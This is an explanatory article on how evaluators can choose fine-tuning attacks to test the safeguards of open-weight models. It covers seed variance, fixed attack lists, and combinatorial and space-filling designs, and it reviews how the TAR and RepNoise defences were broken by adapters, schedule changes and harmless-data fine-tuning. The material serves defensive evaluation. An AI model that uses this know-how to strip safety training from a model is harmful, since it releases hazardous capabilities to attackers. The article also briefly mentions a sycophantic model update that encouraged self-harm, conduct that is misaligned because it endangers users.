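# How to spend a limited test budget on fine-tuning attacks against open-weight model safeguards

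## The choices an evaluator faces and why they multiply

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights, the numbers set during training, anyone can download and change. Developers train safeguards into these models, such as refusing harmful requests, but anyone with a copy can try to remove them with further training. To find out how well a safeguard holds, an evaluator has to carry out some of these attacks, but has the budget to run only a small fraction of the possible ones.

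### Open-weight models and fine-tuning

Inkling, which the company Thinking Machines released in July 2026, is a recent example of an open-weight model. Its 975 billion parameters are free to download from the hosting site Hugging Face (Thinking Machines, *Inkling Model Card*, 2026). *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that most models people call "open source" are only open-weight, because their developers do not release the training data or the training pipeline.

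Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on a new and usually much smaller set of examples. At each step, the training program compares the model's output with the answer in the example and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that makes that answer more likely. The learning rate sets the size of the adjustment. A hospital might fine-tune a model on clinical notes, while an attacker uses the same procedure with examples in which a model complies with harmful requests.

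Changing every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory, so many people train a low-rank adapter instead, usually with a method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). For example, a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. The adapter keeps these fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096. Only the thin matrices change in training, and together they hold 65,536 numbers, 256 times fewer than the original. The 8 is the adapter's rank. A higher rank allows a more complex change but means more numbers to train.

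With adapters, a skilled developer can fine-tune a model on a single multi-GPU machine, at least if the model is small. Tse and colleagues rank such developers above ordinary users, who do not modify weights, and below professional teams and well-resourced actors. The largest models are harder to attack. Just running Inkling at full precision, for example, takes about two terabytes of GPU memory. But a professional team can strip a model's safeguards once and publish the result, which an ordinary user then only needs to download.

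A company that serves a model from its own computers can also filter requests and answers, watch for abuse, close accounts and withdraw the model. These defences only work when traffic passes through the company's machines. A downloaded copy runs on the user's hardware, and the user can leave the filter out. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. When outsiders found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It can't do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month, because nobody can reliably stop people from using and sharing existing copies. Tests of an open-weight model are therefore most useful before release, while the developer can still act on the results.

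### Safeguards in the weights

After release, the only safeguards that remain are those the developer trained into the model. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2024) divides these into refusal training and the removal of harmful knowledge. Refusal training shows the model harmful requests paired with refusals and rewards it for declining. The model still has the harmful knowledge, and a few steps of fine-tuning are often enough to make it answer again.

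Developers can try to remove hazardous knowledge from a model before training, by filtering hazardous text out of the data, or afterwards, by "unlearning", which typically pushes the model's internal representations of hazardous text towards random noise. The evidence favours filtering. Tse and colleagues report that unlearning tends to hide knowledge rather than erase it, and that researchers have broken leading methods by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples, while models trained on filtered data resist far longer. But according to Casper and colleagues, filtering works better for whole scientific domains than for simple tendencies such as toxicity, and one attempt to apply it to gpt-oss was ineffective. A filtered model can also use dangerous information that someone provides.

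The evaluator's harmfulness score depends on whether the safeguard is refusal training or knowledge removal. For refusal training, the natural score is a grade, usually from 0 to 1, for how fully the attacked model complies with harmful requests. For knowledge removal, it is more often the share of correct answers on an exam in the hazardous subject. If each question has four options, a model that knows nothing still gets about 25% right by guessing, so 25% is the baseline. The attacker's training data also differ. Attacks on refusal training use examples of compliance, while attacks on knowledge removal use texts about the subject.

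### The problem in formal terms

Call one full set of choices for an attack a configuration, c, and let C be the configuration space, all the configurations that the evaluation declares to be in scope. Let s be the seed, the number that fixes the random parts of training such as the order of the data, and let S be the set of seeds that the assumed attacker can afford to try. Carrying out configuration c with seed s and scoring the result is one run. It yields a harmfulness score H(c, s) and a measure of general ability U(c, s), which the evaluator compares with the model's ability before the attack, U₀. The worst case is then

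W = max H(c, s), over all c in C and s in S for which U(c, s) ≥ 0.9 U₀.

The evaluator has n runs. The best available evidence about W is Wₙ, the highest score among the runs that meet the condition. It is difficult to choose runs that bring Wₙ close to W and to make a defensible claim about the gap between them.

The condition on U is the utility constraint. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) uses the same threshold of 0.9, which allows a loss of at most a tenth. Without this constraint, a search can select models that comply with harmful requests but give too little useful help for any attacker to want them. In one of the paper's attacks, the configuration with the highest harmfulness score cut a model's accuracy on a general examination from 59% to 18%.

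Many published evaluations have used only one random seed. The developers of the RepNoise defence turned off shuffling of the training data, so their attacks gave the same result every time. Qi and colleagues turned it back on and ran each attack five times. At two of the learning rates, the best of the five runs scored almost as high as the same attack on the undefended model. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports harmful scores of 9.63, 46.21 and 42.20 for RepNoise under a single configuration with three seeds. A rival defence scored between 32.90 and 34.33 on the same seeds. An evaluator who used only the first seed would have ranked RepNoise well ahead, but using either of the other two alone would have reversed the order.

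Taking the maximum over seeds assumes that the attacker reruns failed attacks and keeps the best result, which is realistic when runs are cheap. The average estimates how well an attacker would do in a single try.

The declared space C matters just as much, because W has no meaning without it. An attacker can also prune a model, edit its weights directly or merge it with another, and a study of fine-tuning alone does not test these attacks. Qi and colleagues draw a comparison with burglar-resistant safes, where a TL-15 rating certifies that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. Buyers find the rating useful because it specifies the tools and the time. A claim about a safeguard likewise needs to specify a configuration space and an attacker budget, meaning the number and length of runs that the assumed attacker can pay for.

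### Counting the configurations

A modest search space, adapted from the one Hossain and colleagues use, has five settings. The learning rate spans a factor of 1,000, covered coarsely by seven values, each about 3.2 times the last. Training length takes six values, from 16 to 1,024 steps. There are also three prompt formats, which separate the question from the answer in different ways in the training examples; two schedules, which either hold the learning rate constant or lower it during training; and four adapter ranks.

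| Setting | Values | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 7 | 7 |
| Training length | 6 | 42 |
| Prompt format | 3 | 126 |
| Schedule | 2 | 252 |
| Adapter rank | 4 | 1,008 configurations |
| Seed | 5 | 5,040 runs |

If each run took one hour, including scoring, the full grid would take one machine 210 days for one model and one dataset. The grid also holds fixed the batch size (the number of examples per step) and the optimizer (the rule that turns errors into weight changes), and it excludes attacks that change all the weights. Each additional setting with two values doubles the number of configurations, so ten of them would raise it from 1,008 to more than a million.

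The number of possible training sets is far larger still. Suppose the attacker has a pool of 1,350 harmful examples and trains on 64 of them. Both sizes come from published attacks, though the evaluators who used them kept the dataset fixed. The number of different sets of 64 is 1,350! / (64! × 1,286!), which is more than 10^110. No budget could cover more than a tiny fraction of these, and the attacker could have collected or written many other pools.

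The number of possible datasets makes testing hard because the contents of the data affect whether an attack succeeds. If nearly all sets of 64 examples had the same effect, an evaluator could test one and ignore the other 10^110. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists around ten studies in which the contents of the data had a large impact on an attack's success, and adds that there is no general understanding yet of which configurations a test needs and which are redundant. The minimum number of runs an evaluator needs depends mostly on how many configurations are redundant.

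An attacker needs much less time and money. Casper and colleagues estimate that a fine-tuning attack may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, even against a model that resists thousands of fine-tuning steps. An attacker can also stop at the first configuration that works.

### What a success and a failure each establish

Suppose a developer claims that no attack in the declared space pushes the harmfulness score above 0.5 while keeping the model's general ability. This claim covers all 5,040 runs, so a single run that scores 0.8 within the rules refutes it, however the evaluator found it. A hundred runs that all stay below 0.5 leave 4,940 untried. If the evaluator chose the hundred at random, the results limit the share of runs that could succeed, since common successes would probably have turned up, but a rare success could still have any score above 0.5.

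So, apart from scoring errors, Wₙ can never exceed W, and more runs can raise Wₙ but never lower it. The framework by Tse and colleagues is slightly imprecise here. It describes ordinary tests, which only prompt the model, as a lower bound on worst-case behaviour, and simulated tampering as giving "tighter upper bounds". Fine-tuning may well bring out more than any prompt would, so a fine-tuned model can serve as an upper estimate for prompt attacks. For fine-tuning attacks, however, the best run so far is still a lower bound, because an untried configuration may do better.

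Papers that introduce a defence often report that it resists harmful fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. As far as Casper and colleagues know, the most that any defence has withstood when tested by other teams is several hundred steps. The original tests may have been careful, but they stopped at attack configurations that failed, and other teams then tried different ones.

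An attack can also appear to fail because the evaluator measured the result badly. Qi and colleagues examined a model whose developers had tried to remove knowledge relevant to biological weapons. It scored about 25% on the standard test, no better than guessing. When the researchers put the same questions in the model's own chat format and read its full answers, it scored above 45%, before any attack. The developers later released a version without this flaw. Until then, anyone using the standard format could have wrongly concluded that the knowledge was gone.

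These tests are incomplete, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* holds that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model requires analysing the harm it could do after malicious fine-tuning. There are six main approaches to choosing the runs. A fixed list is a set of attacks that the evaluator chooses in advance and runs against every model. Combinatorial coverage selects a small set of runs in which every pair or triple of setting values occurs together at least once. Adaptive search uses the scores so far to choose the next configuration, often with the help of a surrogate model, which is a statistical model that takes little compute and predicts the scores of configurations not yet run. Random sampling draws configurations from a declared probability distribution, which allows the evaluator to make a statistical statement about the ones not run.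 Tail extrapolation fits a curve to the highest scores observed to predict how strong the best attack would be after many more runs. Expert design spends the budget on a few attacks that specialists build for the model at hand, as in *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, OpenAI's August 2025 study of gpt-oss.

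## Running a fixed list of attacks

A fixed list is the easiest of the six approaches to carry out. A list of 26 attacks with three seeds each takes 78 runs, whatever the results. The runs can all go in parallel, and the team needs no special skill in breaking safeguards. If the list is public, anyone with the weights can repeat the test, and a developer can't quietly leave out the attacks that worked.

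A list also makes models comparable, because when they are all tested with the same attacks, a difference in their scores can't come from one tester having tried harder. Hossain and colleagues say that papers differ so much in their attacks, assumed attackers and metrics that it is hard to tell how promising any defence is. Their benchmark tests 21 models with nine attacks, including plain fine-tuning, multilingual attacks, and fine-tuning combined with jailbreaks (prompting tricks that get a model past its refusals). A list can include attacks this different, which would not fit into one grid of settings.

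For most models, even a short list of attacks would be an improvement. In their review *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper and colleagues write that gpt-oss is the only leading open-weight model they know of whose developer reported running harmful fine-tuning tests before release.

### TAR and its 26 attacks

Tests of a defence called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) show how much a fixed list of attacks can cover and what it can miss, because another team later repeated some of the tests. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) mainly used TAR to try to remove knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber weapons from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, and to stop fine-tuning from restoring it.

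TAR begins with ordinary unlearning, which doesn't last on its own. That step lowered accuracy on a biosecurity exam to 27.3%, but fine-tuning attacks raised it back to an average of 61.6%.

The second stage therefore trains the model against simulated attackers. In each of 750 rounds, the training program fine-tunes the model for 64 steps, as an attacker would. At intervals along the way it checks how evenly the attacked model spreads its guesses over all possible next words, since an even spread means that the model is guessing blindly. The program works out which change to the weights would have kept the spread even, goes back to the weights from before the attack, and makes the change there. A second correction in the same round preserves the model's ability on harmless text. In symbols, the training looks for weights θ that minimise

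λ · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + L_retain(θ),

where attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack and E for the average over such attacks. L_TR is low when the attacked model still guesses blindly on hazardous text, and L_retain is low when the unattacked model keeps its general ability. The factor λ sets the balance between the two, and for biosecurity it was 4. A change worked out at the attacked weights is only approximately right for the original ones. The exact calculation would have to trace the effect of every weight through all 64 steps, which would take far too much computing.

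For biosecurity, the developers simulated six attackers by combining three arrangements of training data with two learning rates. All six used the same optimizer and batch size and changed every weight. The test list is informative only to the extent that it goes beyond these six. Its 26 attacks are spread over the settings as follows.

| Setting | Number of values | Attacks at each value |
|---|---|---|
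| Training data | 4 | 20, 2, 2, 2 |
| Optimizer | 4 | 20, 2, 2, 2 |
| Learning rate | 3 | 12, 12, 2 |
| Schedule | 3 | 21, 3, 2 |
| Batch size | 3 | 22, 2, 2 |
| All weights or an adapter | 2 | 24, 2 |
| Training length | 1 | 26 |

The attacks run for 500 steps, about eight times as long as the simulated ones, and two of them use a dataset absent from TAR's training. But 24 of the 26 use one of the two learning rates from that training. The list covers 3% of the 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 864 configurations that the values in the table allow. Apart from the learning rate, each attack changes at most one setting from its usual value. For example, the attacks that use adapters all keep the usual data, optimizer, schedule and batch size.

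The exam was the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on expert knowledge close to hazardous knowledge. On its biosecurity part, the undefended model scored 70.5%. The TAR model scored 28.1% before the attacks and, on average, 35.2% after them, while models trained with four other unlearning methods scored between 61.3% and 66.0% after the attacks. TAR also lowered accuracy on a general exam from 67.3% to 54.7%.

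Tamirisa and colleagues also report that TAR less reliably resisted adapter-based fine-tuning and some learning rates unlike those in its training. The average of 35.2% hardly reflects the weakness to adapters, because only two of the 26 attacks use them. If 24 attacks left a model at 30% and two brought it to 70%, the average would be 33%, even though an attacker would use one of the two that reach 70%.

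The TAR tests also show a strength of lists: an attack that once worked stays on them. One attack, which trains on two datasets in turn, had broken earlier versions of the defence. When the developers added a 64-step version of it to the attacks simulated in training, accuracy after the full-length attack fell from 58.7% to 29.7%. The average over all 26 attacks fell from 44.9% to 35.2%. The two attacks of this type on the list account for only about 2 of those 10 points, so the extra training also helped against others. However, once a developer trains against an attack, testing with it no longer shows how the model would do against an unexpected one.

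### Repeating the tests with more seeds

Qi and colleagues re-examined TAR and RepNoise (representation noising), the defence whose results changed so much from seed to seed. In *Representation Noising*, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) trained a model to predict harmless text well, predict harmful text badly, and turn its internal representations of harmful text into random noise. The last part matters because a model can learn not to output an answer while its internal layers keep all the information needed to produce it.

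The main test of RepNoise used six attacks, one for each combination of three learning rates and either 1,000 or 10,000 harmful examples. The undefended model, Llama-2-7b-chat, ended with harmfulness scores between 0.47 and 0.74, and the RepNoise model with scores between 0.08 and 0.13. RepNoise showed no such advantage when Tamirisa and colleagues ran five different attacks. Afterward, jailbreaks succeeded 74.5% of the time against the RepNoise model and 72.5% against a model with ordinary refusal training, though the two models came from different generations of Llama.

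For TAR, Qi and colleagues first reran three attacks from the developers' list, using the developers' code and five seeds per attack. In the original tests, two of these attacks had failed completely and the third had brought accuracy to about 45%. In the reruns, the model again began near 25%, no better than guessing, but the best of the five runs exceeded 60% for all three attacks, close to the undefended model's accuracy. Each originally reported score fell within the range of the five reruns. The developers' numbers were therefore plausible results for single runs, but the attacks could do much better with the data in a different order.

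This is clearly a case of too few seeds, since the configurations stayed the same. Suppose an attack succeeds with three seeds in ten. A single run misses it 70% of the time, whereas five runs all miss it only 17% of the time. Averaging over seeds also obscures successful runs. Accuracies of 28%, 28% and 65% average 40%, which looks like a partial failure of the attack, although one run in three succeeded.

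The developers had used several seeds, but a software fault cancelled much of the effect. Tamirisa and colleagues explain in a later note that a library that distributes data among processors replaced their seeds with a default one. The test attacks therefore presented the data only in orders already used in TAR's training. An evaluator can catch this fault by checking that two seeds produce different first batches.

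After correcting it, Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed that the outcome varies at 1,000 steps, the length of the reruns. At 500 steps, they found that resistance held across different orders for nearly all the attacks. In the version of the paper that Qi and colleagues examined, they had claimed resistance for up to 5,000 steps against 28 attacks. In the current version, last revised in February 2025, they claim resistance for hundreds of steps against 26 attacks. The reruns refuted the broader claim, and the exchange led to the narrower one.

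### Attacks that were missing from the list

Repeating the original 26 attacks with more seeds would still have missed an attack on TAR that Qi and colleagues found. They took one of the listed attacks, which gave erratic results and sometimes failed, and changed only its learning-rate schedule. The new version succeeded consistently with the same amount of computing, about 8.8 × 10^17 operations. They had plotted the training loss of the failed attacks to see where training went wrong, then picked a schedule that avoids the problem.

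RepNoise's main test had a similar gap, because all six attacks used harmful examples. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the model on just 100 harmless examples, it largely went back to answering harmful questions. This also counts against the idea that RepNoise had removed the harmful information, because harmless examples could not have put it back.

The adapter result is different because adapters were on TAR's list. Qi and colleagues confirmed that adapter attacks largely break the safeguard. TAR's developers had already run this attack and published its score, which was easy to overlook only because they summarized the results by averages. Reporting the highest score would fix this without extra runs.

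A change of training software is harder to classify. Qi and colleagues kept the models, data and settings but replaced each developer's custom training program with a widely used one from Hugging Face. The attacks on both defences became more successful and more consistent, and RepNoise no longer gave any visible protection. Part of the difference came from an error in the original RepNoise code, which also trained the model to reproduce the questions and the padding (filler that brings examples to equal length). Because this text is of no use to an attacker, the test attack was weaker than a competent attacker's version would be. Other differences between the programs are ordinary design choices. Since an attacker can pick any program, an evaluator should either treat the software as one more setting or use the program that attackers are most likely to use.

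### Errors in the measurement

The case where changing the chat format raised a model's score from about 25% to above 45% belongs to neither group. The model was the first released version of TAR, and nobody had attacked it yet, so neither more seeds nor more configurations would have corrected the score. Qi and colleagues had both people and GPT-4o extract the chosen answers from the free text, and the score rose with either method. Tamirisa and colleagues traced the weakness to the data meant to preserve harmless abilities, which contained a lot of the material the model was supposed to forget. They cleaned the data and retrained the model to produce the second version.

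If the exam can't detect knowledge the model has, every attack on the list looks weaker than it is, and the scores look reassuringly uniform. Checking two or three prompt formats before the first attack uses almost none of the test budget, because it needs no training.

Some flaws in a test do not change its result. In the RepNoise tests, 75.3% of the test questions also appeared in the data used to train the defence and the attacks. Qi and colleagues repeated the attacks with no overlap between the training and test sets and still found no significant difference between the defended and undefended models.

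Measures of general ability can mislead too. The second TAR model showed a moderate loss on the multiple-choice form of the general exam, scoring 55.0% against the original's 65.7%. But its score fell from 74.4% to 4.8% on school mathematics problems, and from 54.7% to 21.1% on programming tasks, often because it produced nonsense. It also answered more harmful requests outside the weapons domain than the original. A list of attacks therefore needs accompanying ability tests, including some that require the model to write out its answers.

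### Claimed and tested resistance

The two case studies fit a contrast that Casper and colleagues draw in their review. Some developers claim that their safeguards withstand fine-tuning on tens of thousands of examples, while other teams' tests have broken such safeguards within several hundred steps. They also report that other teams have undone standard safety training and unlearning within dozens of steps, and that defences that last longer tend to greatly reduce the model's general knowledge and fluency.

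The contrast is real, but one figure counts steps and the other counts examples, and each step uses a whole batch of examples. The 500-step attacks on TAR, mostly with batches of 64, process about 32,000 examples each, counting repeats. The largest attack in the main RepNoise test used 10,000 examples in batches of 4, which makes 2,500 steps. "Several hundred steps" can therefore mean more training data than "ten thousand examples". Hossain and colleagues restate the comparison with both figures in steps, which makes the gap look larger than the review's wording supports. A published list should give the steps, batch size and total compute for each attack.

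Part of the remaining difference arises because developers stop once their attacks fail, while other teams go on to try new ones. Agreeing on a list beforehand removes some of this difference, but developers then know which attacks to prepare for. Casper and colleagues warn that the current lack of common tests gives developers an incentive to game evaluations with superficial safeguards. A common test that never changes could create the same incentive.

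The developers of these defences can reasonably reply that they never promised to stop every attacker. Rosati and colleagues count a defence as viable if the attacker would need more training steps than their budget allows. Tamirisa and colleagues write that tamper resistance raises attackers' initial costs, but that attackers can eventually get around it. Qi and colleagues agree that a safeguard can be useful against a limited threat, for example if it keeps users from removing a model's refusals by accident, but they ask developers to state those limits.

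A limited claim still has to hold within its limits. RepNoise failed on its developers' own data, at learning rates they had used in their own test. Whether TAR's claim holds depends on whether it covers adapter attacks. Its developers assume an attacker with full access to the weights and a reasonable limit on computing, such as 500 steps. Adapter attacks fall within that limit, since in the reruns by Qi and colleagues one took about a fifth less computing than the same attack on all the weights. At 500 steps, the published evidence mostly supports a claim restricted to attacks that change every weight, but that restriction would leave out adapters, which a skilled attacker with little hardware would probably choose first.

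### Which faults a better list can repair

An evaluator can fix many of these faults and keep the list. To account for chance, they can run each attack with several seeds and report the best result. Running 26 attacks with five seeds each takes 130 runs, which may or may not be a better use of the budget than trying more configurations, depending on how much scores vary between seeds. The evaluator can also use well-tested training software, try several prompt formats and add any attack that has worked elsewhere. The checklist by Qi and colleagues recommends most of these measures. It also advises developers who can't test the whole range of attacks to limit their claims to the part they have tested.

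When a new attack is added to the list, old and new scores aren't comparable until someone runs that attack on the old models. For 21 models and five seeds, that takes 105 more runs. If the list stays the same, it gets easier to pass each year as developers train against it. Keeping some attacks secret would slow this down, but then outsiders couldn't repeat the test.

Even a good list has two limits. First, the share of attacks that a model resists is a poor guide to how it would handle attacks in general. If 24 of 26 fail, it doesn't follow that 92% of all attacks would fail, because the 26 aren't a random sample and 20 of them share a dataset. Adding ten near-copies of a failed attack would raise the figure to 94% without making the model any safer. Second, the highest score doesn't have this problem, but it is only a lower bound on the worst case.

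A fixed list is also limited because the evaluator chooses the attacks before seeing how the model reacts. The schedule that broke TAR came from studying failed runs on that model, and a list can include such an attack only after someone has found it. But an evaluator can identify some gaps before running anything, such as missing combinations of settings. TAR's list contained adapters, three schedules and three batch sizes, but never an adapter with a different schedule or batch size.

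## Covering combinations of settings systematically

Besides the learning rate, the 26 attacks on TAR vary five settings: the training data, the optimizer, the schedule, the batch size, and whether the attack changes all the weights or an adapter. There are 101 possible pairs of values from different settings, and 47 of them appear in none of the attacks. Twenty runs could have covered every pair at least once, even with the three learning rates included. Software engineers call this way of choosing tests combinatorial testing.

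Each setting is called a factor, and its values are called levels. A set of runs has t-way coverage if, for any t factors, every combination of their levels occurs in at least one run. With t = 1, every level appears in at least one run. With t = 2, called pairwise coverage, every level of each factor appears with every level of every other factor. When t equals the number of factors, coverage requires the full grid. A list of runs with t-way coverage is called a covering array.

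*Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), bases the method on the observation that most software failures depend on only a few settings or inputs. For example, a router may fail only with a particular protocol and above a certain packet rate. Any set of tests with pairwise coverage would include that combination.

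### The interaction rule

The evidence comes from records of real failures. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004), Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo counted how many conditions had to hold at once to trigger each failure in 329 error reports from a NASA system for scientific data. Kuhn and others had made similar counts for medical devices, an early version of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server. The NIST guide adds two more systems. The figures are the percentage of failures that needed at most the given number of conditions.

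| System | 1 condition | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| NASA system | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| Network security | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Collision avoidance | not reported | 53 | 74 | 89 | 100 | 100 |

NIST calls this pattern the interaction rule, meaning that one or two factors cause most failures and progressively fewer failures involve three or more. The rule summarizes results from only a handful of systems, and some of the data are limited. Only 109 of the 342 medical recalls gave enough detail to count the conditions, and researchers had planted the faults in the collision-avoidance program. Pairwise tests (t = 2) would have caught between 53% and 97% of the faults, depending on the system.

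If no failure needs more than t conditions, t-way coverage finds every failure that the full grid would. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* (updated in 2024) reports several studies in which four-way to six-way coverage found every fault that exhaustive testing had found, though it adds that this is not guaranteed. However, nobody knows the right t in advance. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo suggest basing it on the failure history of similar systems, but there seems to be no such history for fine-tuning attacks.

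### How covering arrays work

Three on-off switches have eight possible combinations, but four runs cover every pair of settings: off-off-off, off-on-on, on-off-on and on-on-off. Each run covers three pairs, one for each choice of two switches, so four runs are enough for all 12. These runs form an orthogonal array, in which every pair occurs equally often. Orthogonal arrays exist only for certain numbers of factors and levels. A covering array only requires every pair to occur at least once, so one always exists.

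The number of runs needed to cover every pair of settings grows slowly as factors are added. Six runs are enough for ten two-level factors, for which the full grid has 1,024 configurations. Each factor can be written as a column of six entries, one per run. Every column starts with a 0 and has three 1s among the other five entries, which can be arranged in exactly ten ways. Any two columns both have a 0 in the first run. They both have a 1 in some other run, because two sets of three can't fit into five places without overlapping. Since the columns differ but have equally many 1s, each also has a 1 somewhere that the other has a 0, which completes the four possible pairs. The same method covers 35 factors in eight runs and 462 in twelve.

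Raising t requires many more runs. If each factor has v levels, any t factors have v^t combinations, and each run covers only one of them. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei give the number of runs as roughly proportional to v^t · log n, where n is the number of factors. For ten factors of four levels each, NIST's free program ACTS generates 30 runs for pairwise coverage, 151 for three-way and 657 for four-way. Doubling the number of factors to twenty raises the pairwise figure only to 37.

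Programs commonly build an array one factor at a time. They start with every combination of levels for the t factors with the most levels. For each further factor, they go down the rows and choose the level that covers the most new combinations, then add rows for any combinations still missing. The result may be larger than necessary, because finding the smallest array is a very hard computational problem. According to the NIST guide, the better algorithms often produce arrays half the size of those from others.

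### Five settings in 42 runs

The search space has 1,008 configurations, which combine seven learning rates, six training lengths, four adapter ranks, three prompt formats and two schedules. Covering every pair of settings from different factors takes at least 42 runs, because the two largest factors, learning rate and training length, form 7 × 6 = 42 pairs and each run can include only one of them.

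| Coverage | Minimum | Runs | With five seeds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | 7 × 6 | 42 | 210 |
| Three-way | 7 × 6 × 4 | 168 | 840 |
| Four-way | 7 × 6 × 4 × 3 | 504 | 2,520 |
| Full grid | 7 × 6 × 4 × 3 × 2 | 1,008 | 5,040 |

Arrays of these sizes exist for this space, and the one below has pairwise coverage. Each cell is one run, labeled with a digit for the adapter rank, a capital letter for the prompt format, and c or d for a constant or decreasing learning rate.

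| | Length 1 | Length 2 | Length 3 | Length 4 | Length 5 | Length 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate 1 | 1Ac | 2Cc | 3Bd | 4Ad | 1Cc | 2Bc |
| Rate 2 | 2Bd | 3Ad | 4Cc | 1Bc | 2Ad | 3Cd |
| Rate 3 | 3Cc | 4Bc | 1Ad | 2Cd | 3Bc | 4Ac |
| Rate 4 | 4Ad | 1Cd | 2Bc | 3Ac | 4Cd | 1Bd |
| Rate 5 | 1Bc | 2Ac | 3Cd | 4Bd | 1Ac | 2Cc |
| Rate 6 | 2Cd | 3Bd | 4Ac | 1Cc | 2Bd | 3Ad |
| Rate 7 | 3Ac | 4Cc | 1Bd | 2Ad | 3Cc | 4Bc |

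The rank goes up by one with each step to the right or down and returns to 1 after 4, so every row and every column contains all four ranks. The formats and schedules follow similar rules.

With randomly chosen settings, 40 runs have a 62% chance (1 − (41/42)^40) of including any given combination of learning rate and training length, so on average they cover 26 of the 42 combinations. Covering all 42 at random would take about 182 runs on average. But the array helps most with these two settings. Prompt format and schedule have only six combinations, and 40 random runs include any given one more than 99.9% of the time.

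The array's advantage also depends on how many settings have to be right for a strong attack. Each row below covers a case where attacks succeed only if every setting in the first column is at one particular level, and the remaining settings don't matter. The other columns give the chance that 42 runs include at least one such attack.

| Settings that must be right | Pairwise array | Random runs |
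|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 100% | 99.8% |
| Learning rate, length | 100% | 64% |
| Learning rate, length, rank | 25% | 22% |
| Learning rate, length, rank, format | 8.3% | 8.0% |
| All five | 4.2% | 4.1% |

The array is clearly better only in the row where two settings must be right together. If one setting decides the outcome, random runs find it anyway, and if three or more must be right together, both methods usually fail.

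Kuhn, Kacker and Lei found something similar in software testing. In one comparison, a pairwise array covered 42.9% of all four-way combinations, while the same number of random tests covered 49.9%. In another, pairwise tests detected slightly fewer events than random ones, and the researchers suggest this may be because the random tests covered more of the larger combinations. For complete coverage, however, random testing needed many more tests than arrays in the configurations they tried, on average 3.9 times as many for all pairs and 3.2 times as many for all four-way combinations.

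### Turning the choice of data into factors

An array needs a short list of levels for each factor, but there are far too many possible training sets to list. The evaluator can instead describe them by three properties: the source of the harmful examples, the number of examples, and the share that is harmful, with harmless text making up the rest. Giving each property three levels multiplies the number of configurations by 27, from 1,008 to 27,216. The lower bound for pairwise coverage stays at 42 because learning rate and training length still have the most levels.

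Some combinations make no sense. For example, the source of the harmful examples is irrelevant when the harmful share is zero. ACTS lets the user declare such combinations invalid. The evaluator should still test a harmful share of zero, since fine-tuning on harmless examples alone was enough to break RepNoise.

The drawback is that the guarantee now applies to the labels and barely extends to the examples in each set. "Sixty-four examples from source A, all harmful" describes a huge number of possible training sets, and each run uses only one. Two sets with the same label may differ in subject, answer style or how directly the answers comply. An evaluator can reduce the risk by drawing a new set for every run. If each source appears in about 14 of the 42 runs, the array then tests about 14 sets from each. But when one run scores much higher than the others, either the settings or the particular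 examples could be the cause, and the evaluator has to repeat the configuration with other sets to find out which.

An evaluator can also apply combinatorial coverage to the fine-tuning examples. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, used it to select images of handwritten digits for training, testing and fine-tuning. The evaluator might label each example by subject, length and style, then build a training set that contains every pair of these labels. The resulting set is varied, but a narrow set may make a stronger attack, and the evaluator can't find that out by testing only the varied one.

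### Designs for continuous settings

A learning rate can take any value in its range, so the evaluator chose the seven levels, which are spaced a factor of 3.2 apart. Suppose strong attacks occupy a window in which the highest learning rate is 1.5 times the lowest. If that window could lie anywhere in the range, the chance that one of the seven levels falls inside it is about 35%, and more seeds or a higher t would not raise that chance.

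Space-filling designs test many more values of each setting. A Latin hypercube with 42 runs divides the range of each setting into 42 equal intervals, on a logarithmic scale for the learning rate, and places one run in each. Each learning-rate interval spans a factor of only 1.18, so at least one run must fall inside the window. But a basic Latin hypercube spreads out each setting separately and does not guarantee even coverage of pairs of settings. If the attack also needs a particular one of the six training lengths, the two or three runs inside the window will miss that length more often than not.

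A Sobol sequence is a fixed list of points that stay evenly spread through the space of settings as more are added. An evaluator can assign its first two coordinates to the learning rate and training length. The first 64 points then cover combinations of the two as evenly as an 8-by-8 grid, with exactly one point in each cell, but they use 64 different values of each coordinate instead of 8. Some pairs of later coordinates are covered less evenly. Settings without a natural order, such as the prompt format, fit less well, and the evaluator has to split a coordinate's range into one part per format.

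*Coverage-Based Designs Improve Sample Mining and Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (2018) compared several designs for choosing the settings of a network that classifies handwritten digits. The paper's own space-filling design consistently did better than existing ones, especially with few runs. An older space-filling design also beat random choice and Sobol designs, although its results often varied more.

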